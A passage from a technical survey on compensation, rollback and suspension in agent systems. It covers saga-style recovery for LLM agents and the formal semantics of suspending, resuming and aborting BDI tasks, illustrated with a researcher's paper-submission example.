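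If the agent has a model of what its actions do, it can compute a repair, so the programmer doesn't have to write one. Gomes and Alferes add a construct for this, $\mathrm{ext}_A(a[\varphi])$. After $a$ has moved the world from state $s_1$ to state $s_2$, the agent looks for the shortest sequence of actions from $s_2$ back to exactly $s_1$. If there is none, it looks for the shortest sequence to some state where the condition $\varphi$ holds. In their example, a supermarket robot tries to put a product on the best shelf. When a later step fails, it carries the product back to the warehouse and tries an ordinary shelf. If neither shelf is available, the stock count in its database also returns to the earlier value.

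Alice's paper number gives a small case in which exact reversal is impossible. Suppose the registry allows only these moves:

```
no number --allocate--> live
live      --cancel----> obsolete
obsolete  --reinstate-> live
```

The agent can reverse a cancellation by reinstating the number, but it can't reverse an allocation, because from "live" it can reach only "obsolete" and "live" again, never "no number". If $\varphi$ is "the paper has no live number", the agent finds a one-step repair, which is to cancel the number.

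The condition $\varphi$ has to be precise. Suppose the registry also lets the agent close the department's account, which makes every number in it obsolete. This also takes one step and satisfies $\varphi$. Gomes and Alferes warn that a very incomplete condition can lead to a state far from the intended one, and that the shortest repair may not be the one that changes least. They leave finding the smallest change to other work.

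Their definition of a reverse plan also has a gap when an action can have several outcomes. It requires that at least one complete run of the plan exists and that every complete run ends in $s_1$. Suppose reinstating a number takes an application and then a confirmation, and the registry may refuse the application. The only complete run ends with a live number, so the plan qualifies, even though a refusal would leave the agent stuck after the first step.

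Gomes and Alferes call a program "repair safe" if all its outside actions have repairs that are certain to succeed. They prove that a program is repair safe if it has no hand-written repairs and every outside action has a reverse plan that works in all circumstances. They conclude that such an agent always leaves the world consistent. However, their model assumes that the world changes only when the agent acts, so it doesn't cover cases where, for example, a customer takes the product off the shelf and the robot can no longer return it to the warehouse.

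Planning researchers also study how to undo actions, even when no task has failed, because an irreversible action can lead a planner into a dead end. *Undoing the Effects of Action Sequences* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2008) describes the conditional reversals that Gomes and Alferes adapt. A reversal is conditional if it works only when certain facts held before the action or hold after it. For example, switching a light off reverses switching it on only if the light was off before.

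*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) defines uniform reversibility, where one fixed reverse plan works in every relevant state. A programmer who pairs $\mathit{send}$ with $\mathit{withdraw}$ implicitly claims that $\mathit{withdraw}$ is such a plan for $\mathit{send}$. The paper shows that checking for reverse plans of limited length is harder than planning with the same limit, and it gives incomplete algorithms that find reverse plans for some of those states. An agent would do better to check for a reverse plan before it acts, because it can then choose another plan if it finds none.

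### Sagas for language-model agents

An LLM-based agent usually has no plan library. The model chooses each tool call as it runs, so programmers can't list the steps and their compensations in advance. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes an ideal in which a run commits only if it has met the task's conditions and violated no invariant, and otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for its intermediate effects. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 attempt some part of this.

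*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has LLMs draw up a plan, which the user approves, and then runs it as a saga. In the travel example, each of the five bookings has a cancellation. The system also records inputs, outputs and dependencies outside the model's context, because models lose track of earlier facts in long conversations. Separate agents with small contexts check the results.

Chang and Geng test SagaLLM on four scheduling problems from REALM-Bench, and they show schedules without counting successes. In one problem, Claude 3.7 replanned a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay and left the oven unattended. In another, a traffic accident triples driving times. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also describe GPT-o1's schedule as feasible. When a driver is 10 minutes into a 40-minute trip, their formula for the delay gives $10 + 3 \times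 30 = 100$ minutes, the same driving time as in GPT-o1's schedule. These problems test whether a system remembers constraints when it replans. The "compensation" in them cancels entries in a timetable, not real bookings.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* compares SagaLLM with RAC, the system that compensates from a log. The paper credits Unruh's group with the principles behind both systems, but notes that her design leaves developers to write most of the recovery logic. The RAC researchers could not run SagaLLM's published code and got no reply from the SagaLLM team, so they filled in the missing parts themselves and compared RAC with this rebuilt version.

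On the five chosen REALM-Bench problems, an ordinary agent without a recovery system succeeded every time, so those results mostly measure resource use. On one problem, SagaLLM used 238,000 tokens and made 137 compensations, while RAC used 9,000 tokens. In the customer-service tasks from the other benchmark, τ²-bench, an agent succeeds if it finishes the job or properly declines it. On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM scored 100 per cent but finished only 2 per cent of the jobs, while RAC scored 99 per cent and finished 99 per cent.

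Three problems that the RAC team added are more informative about the clean-up itself, because their descriptions don't mention the upcoming failures. The table shows the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | Rebuilt SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines break down for a while | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
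| Machines break down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings always fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight problem tests compensation most directly, since the agent has to cancel two successful bookings when the third fails. RAC did best with the smaller model and failed every time with the larger one. The RAC team blame hallucination for the results that got worse with GPT-5.4, but with three runs per cell the difference could also be chance. RAC's rollback procedure is fixed, but in most of these tests it relied on an LLM to work out which tool reverses which. With the smaller model, RAC logged 15 compensations on the flight problem, where two should have been enough.

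SagaLLM's problem was replanning. In an extra run on the permanent breakdowns with no token or iteration limits, it went through ten rounds of planning, made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and stopped without succeeding after 5 million tokens.

RAC shares a weakness with External Transaction Logic. If it finds no compensating tool, it treats the action as having no side effects. Its designers defend this with the example of printing, where no "unprint" tool exists and stopping with an error each time would disrupt normal work. But the rule treats a sent email the same as a harmless query. RAC also always rolls back everything, and its designers leave partial compensation to future work.

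### Holding back effects that nobody can undo

If an action has no compensation, the agent can sometimes postpone it. The system in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) carries out reversible actions, such as hotel reservations, at once and compensates for them if the task aborts. It holds irreversible ones, such as a confirmation email, until the task commits, and meanwhile tells the agent that the email is queued. It can also hold local file changes until the task commits.

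Atomix addresses lost isolation too. Each transaction gets a position in time, $e(T)$, and each resource $r$ has a marker called a frontier, which shows up to what point earlier work on that resource is finished. Let $\mathcal{R}(T)$ be all the resources that the transaction has read or may change. It commits only when

$$\mathit{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}(T).$$

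If Alice's and Bob's submissions were both Atomix transactions, Bob's agent could not commit to the workshop until Alice's submission had committed or aborted. That protects Bob but, like a lock, may make him wait for weeks. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that a transaction cover one phase of work rather than a whole long workflow. But if Alice's agent committed the paper number in a separate phase, Bob would again see a full quota that later opened up. In any case, people outside Atomix see reversible actions immediately.

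Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults into 30 τ-bench retail tasks, so that each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of going wrong. Atomix finished 57 per cent of the tasks with nothing left over, checkpoint replay finished 53 per cent, and a saga-style baseline and five other methods finished between 0 and 7 per cent. Checkpoint replay did worse in a test of irreversible sends. Of 500 messages that should not have gone out, the saga baseline sent 400, checkpoint replay sent 200 and Atomix sent none. Two other baselines also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. All the methods delivered the 500 messages that should have gone out. The researchers wrote their own versions of the baselines for their test system.

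These results depend on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately labelled the email tool as something other than irreversible, Atomix let 300 of the 500 bad messages be sent.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to secrets and permissions. The system makes local changes in a shadow copy, puts outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the whole task before it releases anything. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a password-like key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks harmless on its own, and only the full sequence shows that the message may contain the key. In 45 such risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before release, whereas adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. In five rollback scenarios, it undid local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds and passed all 15 checks on whether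 work could resume. The paper claims database-like rollback only for local state. Once a message has been sent, Cordon can only record what an audit or a compensation would need.

An agent can hold an action back if nothing else in the task depends on its result. Alice's agent could hold its announcement to her co-authors until the submission is complete, but it can't hold the clearance request, because the submission needs the manager's reply. When an action asks an outsider for something, the agent has to carry it out first and compensate later if the task is aborted.

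The tools limit all these systems. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list eight ways in which outside effects can go wrong, including effects that survive an abort and committed effects that depend on provisional ones later withdrawn. They identify four points at which a system that can only call a tool, without knowing how it works inside, cannot give a general guarantee. After examining the standard annotations on 98,291 tools in the official Model Context Protocol registry, they argue for reusable transactional contracts between agents and tools. *Agent libOS* (2026) reaches a similar view from a survey of existing systems. Guarantees about outside effects in those systems depend on specific mechanisms, such as compensations or records that suppress duplicate calls, and in one case on a proof that excludes outside calls.

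Proposals also differ on whether permission to do something includes permission to undo it. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rule that permits an action under some condition also permits its compensation if the condition later becomes false. *Agent libOS* never compensates automatically, and treats any compensation as a protected operation that needs its own permission. The first policy keeps an abort from stalling for lack of permission, but a compensation has effects of its own, which is a reason to require separate permission. If Alice's agent loses its access to the registry on the day she withdraws, the first policy would still let it cancel her number, and the second would leave the number live until someone approved the cancellation.

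## Suspending a task and deciding how it restarts

A suspended task can stay half-finished for weeks, whereas a saga ends with every step done or the finished steps compensated. The agent therefore has to decide what to give back during the pause and what it will need again. When the pause ends, it must also check whether the rest of the plan still makes sense. Thangarajah and colleagues gave a procedure for this in 2008, and Harland and colleagues combined it with aborting in a 2015 article.

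### Pausing the subtree and suspending it from the top

In both versions a plan can have a suspend-method and a resume-method. When the agent decides to suspend a task, it first tags the task and everything in progress beneath it as inactive. Any action in progress is allowed to finish, but inactive tasks take no further steps. The agent then works down from the top and suspends each task properly.

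To suspend a goal, the agent marks it as suspended and then suspends the plan it is running for that goal, if it has chosen one. To suspend a plan, it follows these steps in the 2008 version:

1. Run the plan's suspend-method, if there is one.
2. Check whether the plan is still inactive, because the method may have aborted it or let it continue.
3. If the plan is still inactive, mark it as suspended, suspend its current subgoals in the same way, and stop any waiting.

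The agent pauses everything first because a suspend-method can take time. Suppose Alice puts her paper on hold and the agent starts withdrawing the clearance request. If the clearance plan were still running, the manager's approval could arrive during the withdrawal, and the plan would record the paper as clear.

An abort runs its clean-up from the bottom up, so that each child task can still use what its parent set up. Suspension runs from the top down because a plan's suspend-method can determine what happens to the tasks beneath it. According to the 2008 paper, the agent might abort a plan that is easy to redo, or let one finish if it is quick and uses no resources. If the children were suspended first, they would already have cleaned up before the parent's suspend-method could determine this.

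The same paper illustrates this with Alice's conference travel. Once the agent has travel authorisation, it collects quotes and prepares her registration in parallel. The registration plan opens a session on a website, enters Alice's details and submits an invoice. If she puts the trip on hold while the agent is entering her details, letting the agent finish the form may be simplest. The registration plan's suspend-method can exempt that subgoal from the pause, and its resume-method later removes the exemption.

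The top-down order suits clean-up less well. Suppose the registry took back the numbers of papers on hold, and the company filed clearance requests under those numbers. The submission plan would cancel its number first, and the clearance plan would then try to withdraw a request filed under a cancelled number. A suspend-method contains both decisions, which should come early, and clean-up, which should often come late. An agent could make the decisions on the way down the tree and clean up on the way back up, but neither version of the procedure splits the method this way.

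### The conditions that control suspension

The 2015 translation into CAN uses the same kind of task identifiers as the translation for aborts. The agent adds the belief $\mathit{suspend}(v)$ or $\mathit{resume}(v)$ when it decides to suspend or resume task $v$, and $\mathit{suspended}(v)$ records that the task is on hold. Writing $v^*$ for the parent of $v$, the main definitions are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
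\mathit{to\_suspend}(v) &\equiv (\mathit{suspend}(v)\land\neg\mathit{resume}(v))\lor\mathit{to\_suspend}(v^*)\\
\mathit{pause}(v) &\equiv \mathit{to\_suspend}(v)\lor\mathit{to\_abort}(v)\\
\mathit{ready}(v) &\equiv \neg\mathit{pause}(v)\land\neg\mathit{suspended}(v)\\
\mathit{SC}(v) &\equiv (\mathit{suspend}(v)\lor\mathit{suspended}(v^*))\land\mathit{pause}(v)\\
\mathit{RC}(v) &\equiv \mathit{resume}(v)\lor(\neg\mathit{suspended}(v^*)\land\mathit{suspended}(v)\land\neg\mathit{suspend}(v))
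\end{aligned}
$$

Every ordinary step waits for $\mathit{ready}(v)$. Deciding to suspend the submission makes $\mathit{pause}$ true for the whole subtree at once, so $\mathit{ready}$ becomes false there and all ordinary work stops. The suspend condition, $\mathit{SC}$, becomes true for a child only when its parent is suspended, so the methods run one level at a time. The resume condition, $\mathit{RC}$, also passes from parent to child. Its last part, $\neg\mathit{suspend}(v)$, keeps a subtask on hold if the agent had suspended it separately. For example, if Alice had suspended the writing before she suspended the whole submission, resuming the submission would leave the writing on hold.

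A monitoring program runs beside each task. It waits until $\mathit{SC}$ or $\mathit{RC}$ is true, runs the matching method, and starts waiting again. As printed, $\mathit{SC}$ stays true after the task is suspended, so the monitor would run the suspend-method again and again, and Alice's manager would receive a stream of cancellations. Deleting the $\mathit{suspend}$ belief afterwards doesn't help, because that makes $\mathit{RC}$ true for the top task and the submission restarts immediately. Adding $\neg\mathit{suspended}(v)$ to $\mathit{SC}$ and requiring $\mathit{suspended}(v)$ throughout $\mathit{RC}$ fixes both problems. Harland and colleagues probably intended the first change, since they describe $\mathit{pause}$ in words as applying to tasks that the agent has not suspended yet.

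The 2008 translation avoids the repetition because its monitor is a fixed sequence. With $::$ for waiting, it is

$$(h_v\lor(H_v\land s_{v^*}))::P_S;\ {+s_v};\ (\neg H_v\land\neg s_{v^*})::P_R;\ {-s_v}$$

Here $h_v$ means that the agent has decided to pause $v$ itself, $H_v$ that $v$ is paused for any reason, and $s_v$ that $v$ is suspended. The agent must run the resume-method $P_R$ before it can run the suspend-method $P_S$ again.

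The sequence also marks the task as suspended only after its method has finished, so a child cannot start its own method while the parent's method is still determining how the child is handled. The 2015 translation sets the mark first, which allows the two methods to overlap, and has no counterpart to the 2008 belief $c_v$, which exempts a subtask from the pause. The later version therefore loses much of the intended benefit of the top-down order, although its informal description still allows a suspend-method to let a plan continue.

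The older version also has a fault. The plan for collecting quotes has a suspend-method that tells the travel office the trip is on hold. The method does this by posting an event with the paused task's identifier. If the plan that sends the notice is translated like every other plan, its steps wait until that task is active again, so the office would hear about the pause only when it was over. Running the method under an identifier with no paused ancestor would fix this, just as a fresh identifier would fix the similar problem with abort-methods.

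### Suspending and resuming the paper submission

Only the clearance plan that asks the manager has methods for suspension. Its suspend-method withdraws the request, and its resume-method sends it again. The specified behaviour is as follows:

| Stage | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| Alice puts the paper on hold | It pauses the submission and both branches beneath it |
| Submission goal and plan | It marks them as suspended and keeps the paper number |
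| Clearance goal and plan | It marks them as suspended, withdraws the request and stops waiting for a reply |
| Writing goal and plan | It marks them as suspended |
| Alice returns to the paper | It reactivates the submission goal and plan, after checking the plan's in-condition |
| Clearance goal and plan | It reactivates them, sends a new request and waits for a reply |
| Writing goal and plan | It reactivates them and goes on tracking her work |

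The manager might still answer the old request during the pause, perhaps because she approved it before she saw the cancellation. The rules that record her reply are not part of the suspended task, so the agent still adds the belief that the reply was positive. When the agent reactivates the clearance goal, the goal's success condition is already true, and the agent could submit the paper based on her approval of a request it had withdrawn. The clearance plan's resume-method may run too late to delete the old reply, because the agent reactivates a goal before the plan beneath it. A safer design would record which request each reply answers.

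Besides the cancelled paper number and the missing second request, the printed run in Orpheus differs from this specification in the order of its clean-up. The agent withdraws the request before it cancels the number, so the child cleans up before its parent.

The commentary on the run suggests a single cause. In it, Harland and colleagues write that the agent executes the plans' abort-methods during the suspension and that none of the suspended plans has a resume-method, although their table of methods gives the clearance plan both a suspend-method and a resume-method. The prototype seems to have run the clean-up for an abort, in the abort order, and then restarted the plans. The run still ends in a successful submission, but only because the researchers supplied the manager's approval as an input. In the example, this means that she approved a request the agent had withdrawn, and the agent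 submitted the paper under a cancelled number.

### Where the work picks up again

Suppose the agent suspends Alice's conference travel while it is entering her details, and the web session expires overnight. The plan for entering details has the in-condition that a session is active, and the agent has no other plan for that subgoal. Thangarajah and colleagues raised this case in 2008 as a problem for their own default rule, and it shows clearly how the other rules differ. The entries for Jadex and for JAM, a BDI architecture for mobile agents, follow Thangarajah and colleagues' descriptions of those platforms.

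| Restart rule | What the agent checks | What happens to the registration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jason: continue where the task stopped | Nothing | The agent tries to enter the next detail, and the action probably fails |
| JAM: recheck the goal's context, then continue or give up | Whether the goal still applies | The agent gives up if the context mentions the session, and otherwise continues as in Jason |
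| Jadex: end the plans on suspension and pursue the goal afresh | Whether the goal applies again | The agent starts the registration plan from the beginning and opens a new session |
| CAN, by default | The in-conditions of the suspended plans | The agent aborts the plan for entering details, finds no alternative, and the subgoal fails |
| CAN, with a resume-method | Whatever the method tests | The agent can open a new session and carry on |
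| Re-establish lost conditions | Context conditions and in-conditions | The agent keeps the task on hold until it has opened a new session |
| Repair the plan | What the remaining steps need | The agent adds a step that opens a session and keeps what it can of the rest |

In JAM and Jadex, "context" means a condition that must hold for a goal to remain applicable. It is closer to an in-condition than to a plan's context condition.

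Jadex's fresh start works well in the web session case because opening a session is easy to repeat, provided the goal's context concerns something like funding. If the context required an active session, the agent would wait for a session that only its own plan would open. A fresh start also works badly for the paper submission, because repeating the first step would get a second paper number.

Jason, by contrast, would keep the paper number, but would also go on waiting for an answer to the withdrawn clearance request unless the programmer wrote a plan for the resumption event. When the session has expired, the agent can at least learn from the failed action that something is wrong. If the website accepted the entries and then discarded them, the agent would get no such warning.

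The default rule in CAN works best when the agent has another plan. If Alice is promoted while the submission is on hold, the agent switches to the clearance plan for senior staff, as it would have done without the pause. In Jason, the agent would resume the old plan and keep seeking an approval she no longer needs.

Although in-conditions and context conditions both concern when a plan is suitable, the agent checks only in-conditions when it resumes a task. Thangarajah and colleagues justified this in 2008 on the grounds that the agent has already chosen its plan. Another reason is that a plan's own steps can make its context condition false. If a plan for getting a paper number applies only to papers that have none, its first successful step makes the condition false, and checking it again after a pause would abort a plan that was working. Without this check, however, the agent misses some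 real changes. If it chose a clearance plan because the manager was in the office, and she has since gone on leave, it will still send her the new request. The programmer has to turn any condition that matters later into an in-condition, or test it in the resume-method. The 2008 paper is inconsistent on this point, because its closing discussion states that the agent should check both kinds of condition on resumption.

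A resume-method on the registration plan could open a new session before the agent reaches the plan for entering details, because resumption also runs from the top down. This works in the 2008 procedure, where the agent checks in-conditions when it resumes. In the 2015 version, the agent aborts a plan as soon as its in-condition becomes false, even while the plan is suspended. It would therefore abort the plan for entering details before morning, and a resume-method would run too late to prevent this. Harland and colleagues also write that a resume-method may repair a plan whose in-condition has failed, which is possible only if the agent ignores in-conditions while the plan is suspended.

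If the website discarded the half-filled form, a new session makes the in-condition true again but does not restore the first half of Alice's details. The agent then has to restart the plan for entering details from its first step, continue the registration plan above it from where it stopped, and leave the travel authorisation alone. Resume-methods can produce this combination, which a single rule for the whole tree cannot, but they require more work from the programmer.

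If a suspended plan has not taken its first step, the agent loses nothing by choosing again. The 2008 paper suggests dropping such a plan and letting the agent select a plan when it resumes the goal. The formal version leaves this out because it would need a significant change to CAN.

Goals that keep a condition true restart differently. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) covers them along with ordinary goals. In the 2011 paper on goal states, Thangarajah and colleagues give the example of a robot's goal of keeping its battery charged. If the agent suspends this goal while the robot is returning to base to recharge, it aborts the trip. When it reactivates the goal, it goes back to monitoring the battery and plans a new trip if the charge is still too low. Starting afresh is sensible here because the agent needs to know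 only the battery level.

### Re-establishing conditions and repairing plans

An agent can also try to make the old plan workable again, rather than choosing between it and a new one. Thangarajah and colleagues cite a method by Hayashi and others that keeps track of the conditions for a hierarchy of suspended goals and the actions needed to restore them. The agent keeps the task suspended and pursues the missing condition as a separate goal. It can achieve that goal quickly for the web session, but if the missing condition is that it is safe to travel, it can only wait.

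*CAMP-BDI* (White, 2017) reviews work on plan repair for BDI agents and distinguishes repair, which changes the steps of the existing plan, from replanning, which generates a new plan from the current state. One system it describes, O-Plan, records which step supplies each condition that a later step needs. When something changes in the outside world, O-Plan inserts the change into the plan as if it were a step. It repairs the plan only if the change removes a condition that a later step needs and no other step supplies.

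An agent could treat everything that happened during a pause this way. The expired session removes a condition the next step needs, so the agent has to open a new one. A change in hotel prices would need no repair if no remaining step depended on it. But the same test would overlook Alice's promotion, which breaks nothing in the old clearance plan and only makes a better plan available. White also describes a method by Fritz and McIlraith that would catch the promotion, because it checks whether a plan is still the best one as well as whether it still works.

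Another method in White's review, by Boella and Damiano, closely fits a goal-plan tree. It starts at the step whose conditions no longer hold and moves up the tree, withdrawing one plan choice at a time until it finds an acceptable alternative. In the expired-session example, the agent would first look for another way to enter the details and would reconsider the whole registration only if it found none.

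The evidence is mixed on whether repairing a plan is more efficient than replanning. White reports that in van der Krogt and de Weerdt's logistics experiments, repair was more efficient and broke fewer commitments between agents. Komenda and colleagues found that repair needed less communication than replanning when the agents' work was tightly coupled. However, Nebel and Koehler showed that repair has no guaranteed advantage in the worst case if the agent must keep as much of the old plan as possible. These studies deal with plans that fail during execution. After a long pause, more of the plan's conditions may no longer hold, so repair could save less.

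### Reconsideration conditions

An agent that suspends a task often knows what it is waiting for. In the 2008 procedure, the agent attaches a reconsideration condition, such as the arrival of more funding for Alice's laptop, to the highest task it suspends. When the condition becomes true, the agent includes the task in its next round of deliberation. It may then resume the task, keep it on hold with a new condition, abort it, or do something else first.

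The agent should deliberate before restarting a task because the restart condition covers only the original obstacle. By the time the money arrives, Alice may not want the laptop any more, or something more important may need the same money. Automatic restarts can also recreate the conflict that led to the suspension. If the agent has suspended two purchases until the budget grows, a small increase could restart both even though it covers only one.

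In a later episode of the robot rescue in the 2011 paper, the obstacle changes. The robot, Alpha, has suspended its search for another survivor, and the reconsideration condition is the survivor's arrival at the base. When the survivor arrives, Alpha has 30 minutes of battery left and needs at least 15 to get back to its search area, so it recharges before resuming the search.

In the formal trace of this example, the agent reactivates the search, discovers that it will run out of power, and suspends the search again. The false start does Alpha no harm. If the clearance plan restarted and stopped in the same way, the manager would get a new request and then an immediate cancellation. An agent should therefore finish deliberating before it runs any resume-method.

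Thangarajah and colleagues describe the condition in 2011 as a "note" from the agent to itself. It is a sufficient reason to look at the task again but not a necessary one, since the agent can also decide to resume for other reasons. Their formal rule is stricter. If $C$ is the reconsideration condition of goal $g$, the rule allows the agent to act only when

$$C\land\mathit{reconsider}(g)$$

holds, where the second part records the agent's own decision. This prevents an automatic restart, but it also prevents an early one. If Alice finds money elsewhere and tells the agent to buy the laptop now, the agent has to wait until the condition about its usual account is true. The rule would match the description better if $C$ prompted the deliberation and only the agent's decision controlled the restart.

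In the 2011 design, an agent that reconsiders a suspended goal can abort it, suspend it again, reactivate it with its old plans, restart it, or drop it. Restarting ends the suspended plans and returns the goal to the state of one the agent has not begun. The agent therefore decides in each case whether to continue or start afresh, a choice that most platforms fix in advance.

The framework gives less guidance on when the agent should make that decision. In 2008, an agent that reconsidered a suspended task still resumed it by default, and the developer had to add a procedure for anything more careful. The 2015 semantics replaces attached conditions with a plain signal to resume and leaves the conditions to future work. No version specifies what happens if the condition never becomes true. Alice's paper number could stay reserved indefinitely unless the agent also has a date to reconsider.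 The 2008 paper mentions that the agent might store the expected length of the suspension, which could supply such a date.

### Aborting a task that is already on hold

Suppose Alice puts the paper on hold and then learns that she cannot travel. In the 2015 procedure, the agent aborts the suspended submission without resuming it first, running the usual abort-methods from the bottom up. It therefore doesn't send a new clearance request that it would then have to withdraw.

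The clearance plan's abort-method is the same as its suspend-method, so the agent withdraws the request a second time. But the agent kept the paper number during the suspension and has to cancel it now. An agent that treated every suspended task as already cleaned up would leave the number in the registry.

The definitions as printed could produce more messages than the repeated cancellations in the Orpheus run. The condition $\mathit{pause}$ covers aborts as well as suspensions, so the abort signal also makes $\mathit{SC}$ true for tasks with a suspended parent. The agent could then run the suspend-methods again alongside the abort-methods. Adding $\neg\mathit{suspended}(v)$ to $\mathit{SC}$ prevents this too.

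Whether a repeated cancellation does harm depends on how the cancellation works. Marking a paper number as obsolete is idempotent, so repeating it is harmless. If the cancellation reduces the department's count of live papers by one, repeating it would remove somebody else's paper from the total. Withdrawing "Alice's latest request" twice could be worse, because the second message might cancel a request for a different paper.

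When a cancellation is not idempotent, the abort-method has to check whether there is anything left to cancel. For that check to work, the suspend-method must delete the belief that a request is pending, and the resume-method must add it again. The Orpheus runs never update that belief, so a check would not have stopped the second cancellation.

### What would settle the choice of restart rule

The papers on suspension rely on examples, and the suitable rule varies between them. Continuing suits the paper number example, starting again suits the web session, and aborting the old plan suits Alice's promotion. None of these papers compares the rules experimentally.

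A useful experiment would run one plan library under each rule while varying the length of the pauses, how often the world changes during them, how many alternative plans the agent has and how much work it takes to repeat a step. White's evaluation could serve as a model. He ran his own system and a reactive one in the same simulated logistics world at several levels of disturbance, and measured successful deliveries, actions per goal, planning effort and messages. For restart rules, the experiment should also count repeated outside actions, such as requesting a second paper number, and steps taken on outdated beliefs, because a rule that completes more goals may not be better if it does so by sending the manager three requests each time.

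The two most useful properties to prove would be that each suspended plan runs its suspend-method once per pause, and that no ordinary step runs before the resume-methods above it have finished. The 2015 definitions as printed have neither property, so they would need repair before anyone could base an experiment on them.

There are also no reports of how often programmers would need to override a default rule in real plan libraries. A default saves them work only if it is right for most plans. Someone could go through the plans of a deployed system and record whether each should continue, restart or try an alternative after a pause of an hour or a month. If most plans needed their own resume-method, the choice of default would matter much less than making those methods easy to write and test.

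## Whether an abort should undo sub-tasks that had already finished

Suppose Alice is still writing her paper when she learns that she cannot travel, and she tells the agent to abort the submission. The agent has already obtained the paper number and her manager's clearance, and both are still in place.

### When the clearance has already arrived

If the agent simply drops the submission, the registry keeps a live paper number and the company keeps a clearance for a paper that nobody will submit.

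When clean-up methods are attached to plans, an abort reaches only active tasks. The clearance plan has already ended, so its abort-method doesn't run. The submission plan is still active, but its abort-method only cancels the paper number, so the clearance stands, against company policy. Similarly, if Alice puts the paper on hold after the approval, no plan with a suspend-method is running, so the agent keeps the clearance during the pause.

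By then the agent has also lost its instructions for withdrawing the clearance. The translated program puts the abort-method after the $\triangleright$ sign, so it can run only if the part before the sign fails. When the clearance plan succeeds, CAN discards everything after the sign.

The programmer can make up for this in the submission plan's abort-method:

$$((?\mathit{clear};\ !\mathit{revoke}) \triangleright \mathrm{nil});\ !\mathit{cancelnumber}$$

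The submission plan now depends on the results of the clearance plans. In the Orpheus traces, the agent believes $\mathit{clear}$ either after the manager approves or after Alice's promotion lets it register a form instead. That belief alone doesn't show whether the agent has to reverse the approval or the registration.

In a medical example from Gomes and Alferes, an agent treats flu with one of two medicines, each of which has a countermeasure. The agent checks the patient's reaction only after it has chosen and given a medicine. If the reaction is bad, it has to counter the medicine it gave. In their logic, the treatment rule doesn't include the countermeasures, because the agent collects every external action that has a repair, whichever rule it came from. If clean-up methods were attached to plans instead, the treatment plan would need its own list of medicines and countermeasures, which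 somebody would have to update for each new medicine.

A saga undoes finished steps in the same way, revoking Alice's clearance first and then cancelling the number. But the compensation has to suit what the step has led to, because a message that withdraws a pending request may have no effect on a clearance the manager has already granted.

An agent with a log can also clean up after completed goals, but whether it does depends on how the designer words the clean-up goal. If the goal is "no request for this paper is pending", the agent does nothing, because the manager's reply has already made that true. For the agent to undo the clearance, the goal has to be "no clearance for this paper is pending or in force".

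### When there is no paper number yet

Suppose Alice cancels after the agent has started the submission plan but before it has asked the registry for a number. Dropping the plan is the right response because there is nothing to clean up. A saga also does nothing, since no step has run, and an agent with a log finds no entry to act on. But the submission plan is active, so its abort-method runs and asks the registry to cancel a number that doesn't exist.

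The 2007 example has this problem even without an abort. Cancelling the number is also the submission plan's failure-method, and getting the number is the plan's first subgoal. If the registry refuses to allocate a number, the plan fails and the agent asks the registry to cancel a number that was never allocated.

As with the clearance request, the abort-method has to test how far the plan got. For the paper number, it could be

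$$(?\mathit{allocated}(N);\ !\mathit{cancel}(N)) \triangleright \mathrm{nil}.$$

The method needs the number itself, but in the Orpheus traces the belief $\mathit{allocated}$ records only that a number exists. An agent handling two papers could not use this belief to choose the right one.

*Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes ways to estimate how far a goal has progressed, with an implementation in CAN and an example about an autonomous rover. Such an estimate could help an agent decide whether to finish a task instead of aborting it. It would not be enough to decide what to undo, because clean-up requires knowing which steps ran, and two plans that are equally far along can have had different effects.

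Knowing which steps ran is hardest when the abort arrives during a step. In CAN, an action and its effect on the agent's beliefs happen together, so the agent finishes getting the number and the test then finds it. But if a real registry's reply is lost, the agent has no record of the number, so neither a clean-up that relies on the test nor a saga that compensates only confirmed steps would cancel it.

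Documentation from Restate, a platform for programs that have to survive crashes, shows a way around this. In its example, an LLM agent books a trip, and each booking tool adds its own cancellation to a list before it makes the booking. If an error ends the run, the program runs the listed cancellations in reverse order, so it may try to cancel a booking that never went through. This is safe if repeating the cancellation does no harm and if the cancellation uses an identifier that existed before the booking, as the example code appears to do. Restate recommends idempotent cancellations because the program may retry them. The example also turns off parallel tool calls so that the bookings happen in a single order that can be reversed.

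### Attaching clean-up to actions, plans or goals

A saga can undo finished steps because the system keeps each compensation until the whole job ends. A saga also has smaller units than a plan, but small units alone wouldn't be enough. If a programmer used the 2007 construct $\mathrm{FAb}$ to put an abort-method on the single action of sending the clearance request, the construct would end as soon as the agent had sent the request, so the method could run only if the abort arrived during the sending.

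An abort-method can last longer if the programmer wraps it around the steps that come after the one it undoes. For three steps in sequence, this gives

$$T_1;\ \mathrm{FAb}\bigl(T_2;\ \mathrm{FAb}(T_3,\ C_2,\ C_2),\ C_1,\ C_1\bigr).$$

If $T_3$ fails, or the agent aborts the job during $T_3$, the agent runs $C_2$ and then $C_1$, as a saga would. If the agent aborts during $T_1$, it runs no compensation, although an action already in progress may still finish and leave its effect behind. An abort during $T_2$ can leave the effect of a $T_2$ action behind in the same way.

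The submission is harder to write this way because the clearance arrives in one parallel branch while Alice is writing in the other. The agent has to be able to revoke the clearance during the writing and also during the final step:

```
!number;
FAb( ( !clearance; FAb(written :: nil, !revoke, !revoke)
       in parallel with
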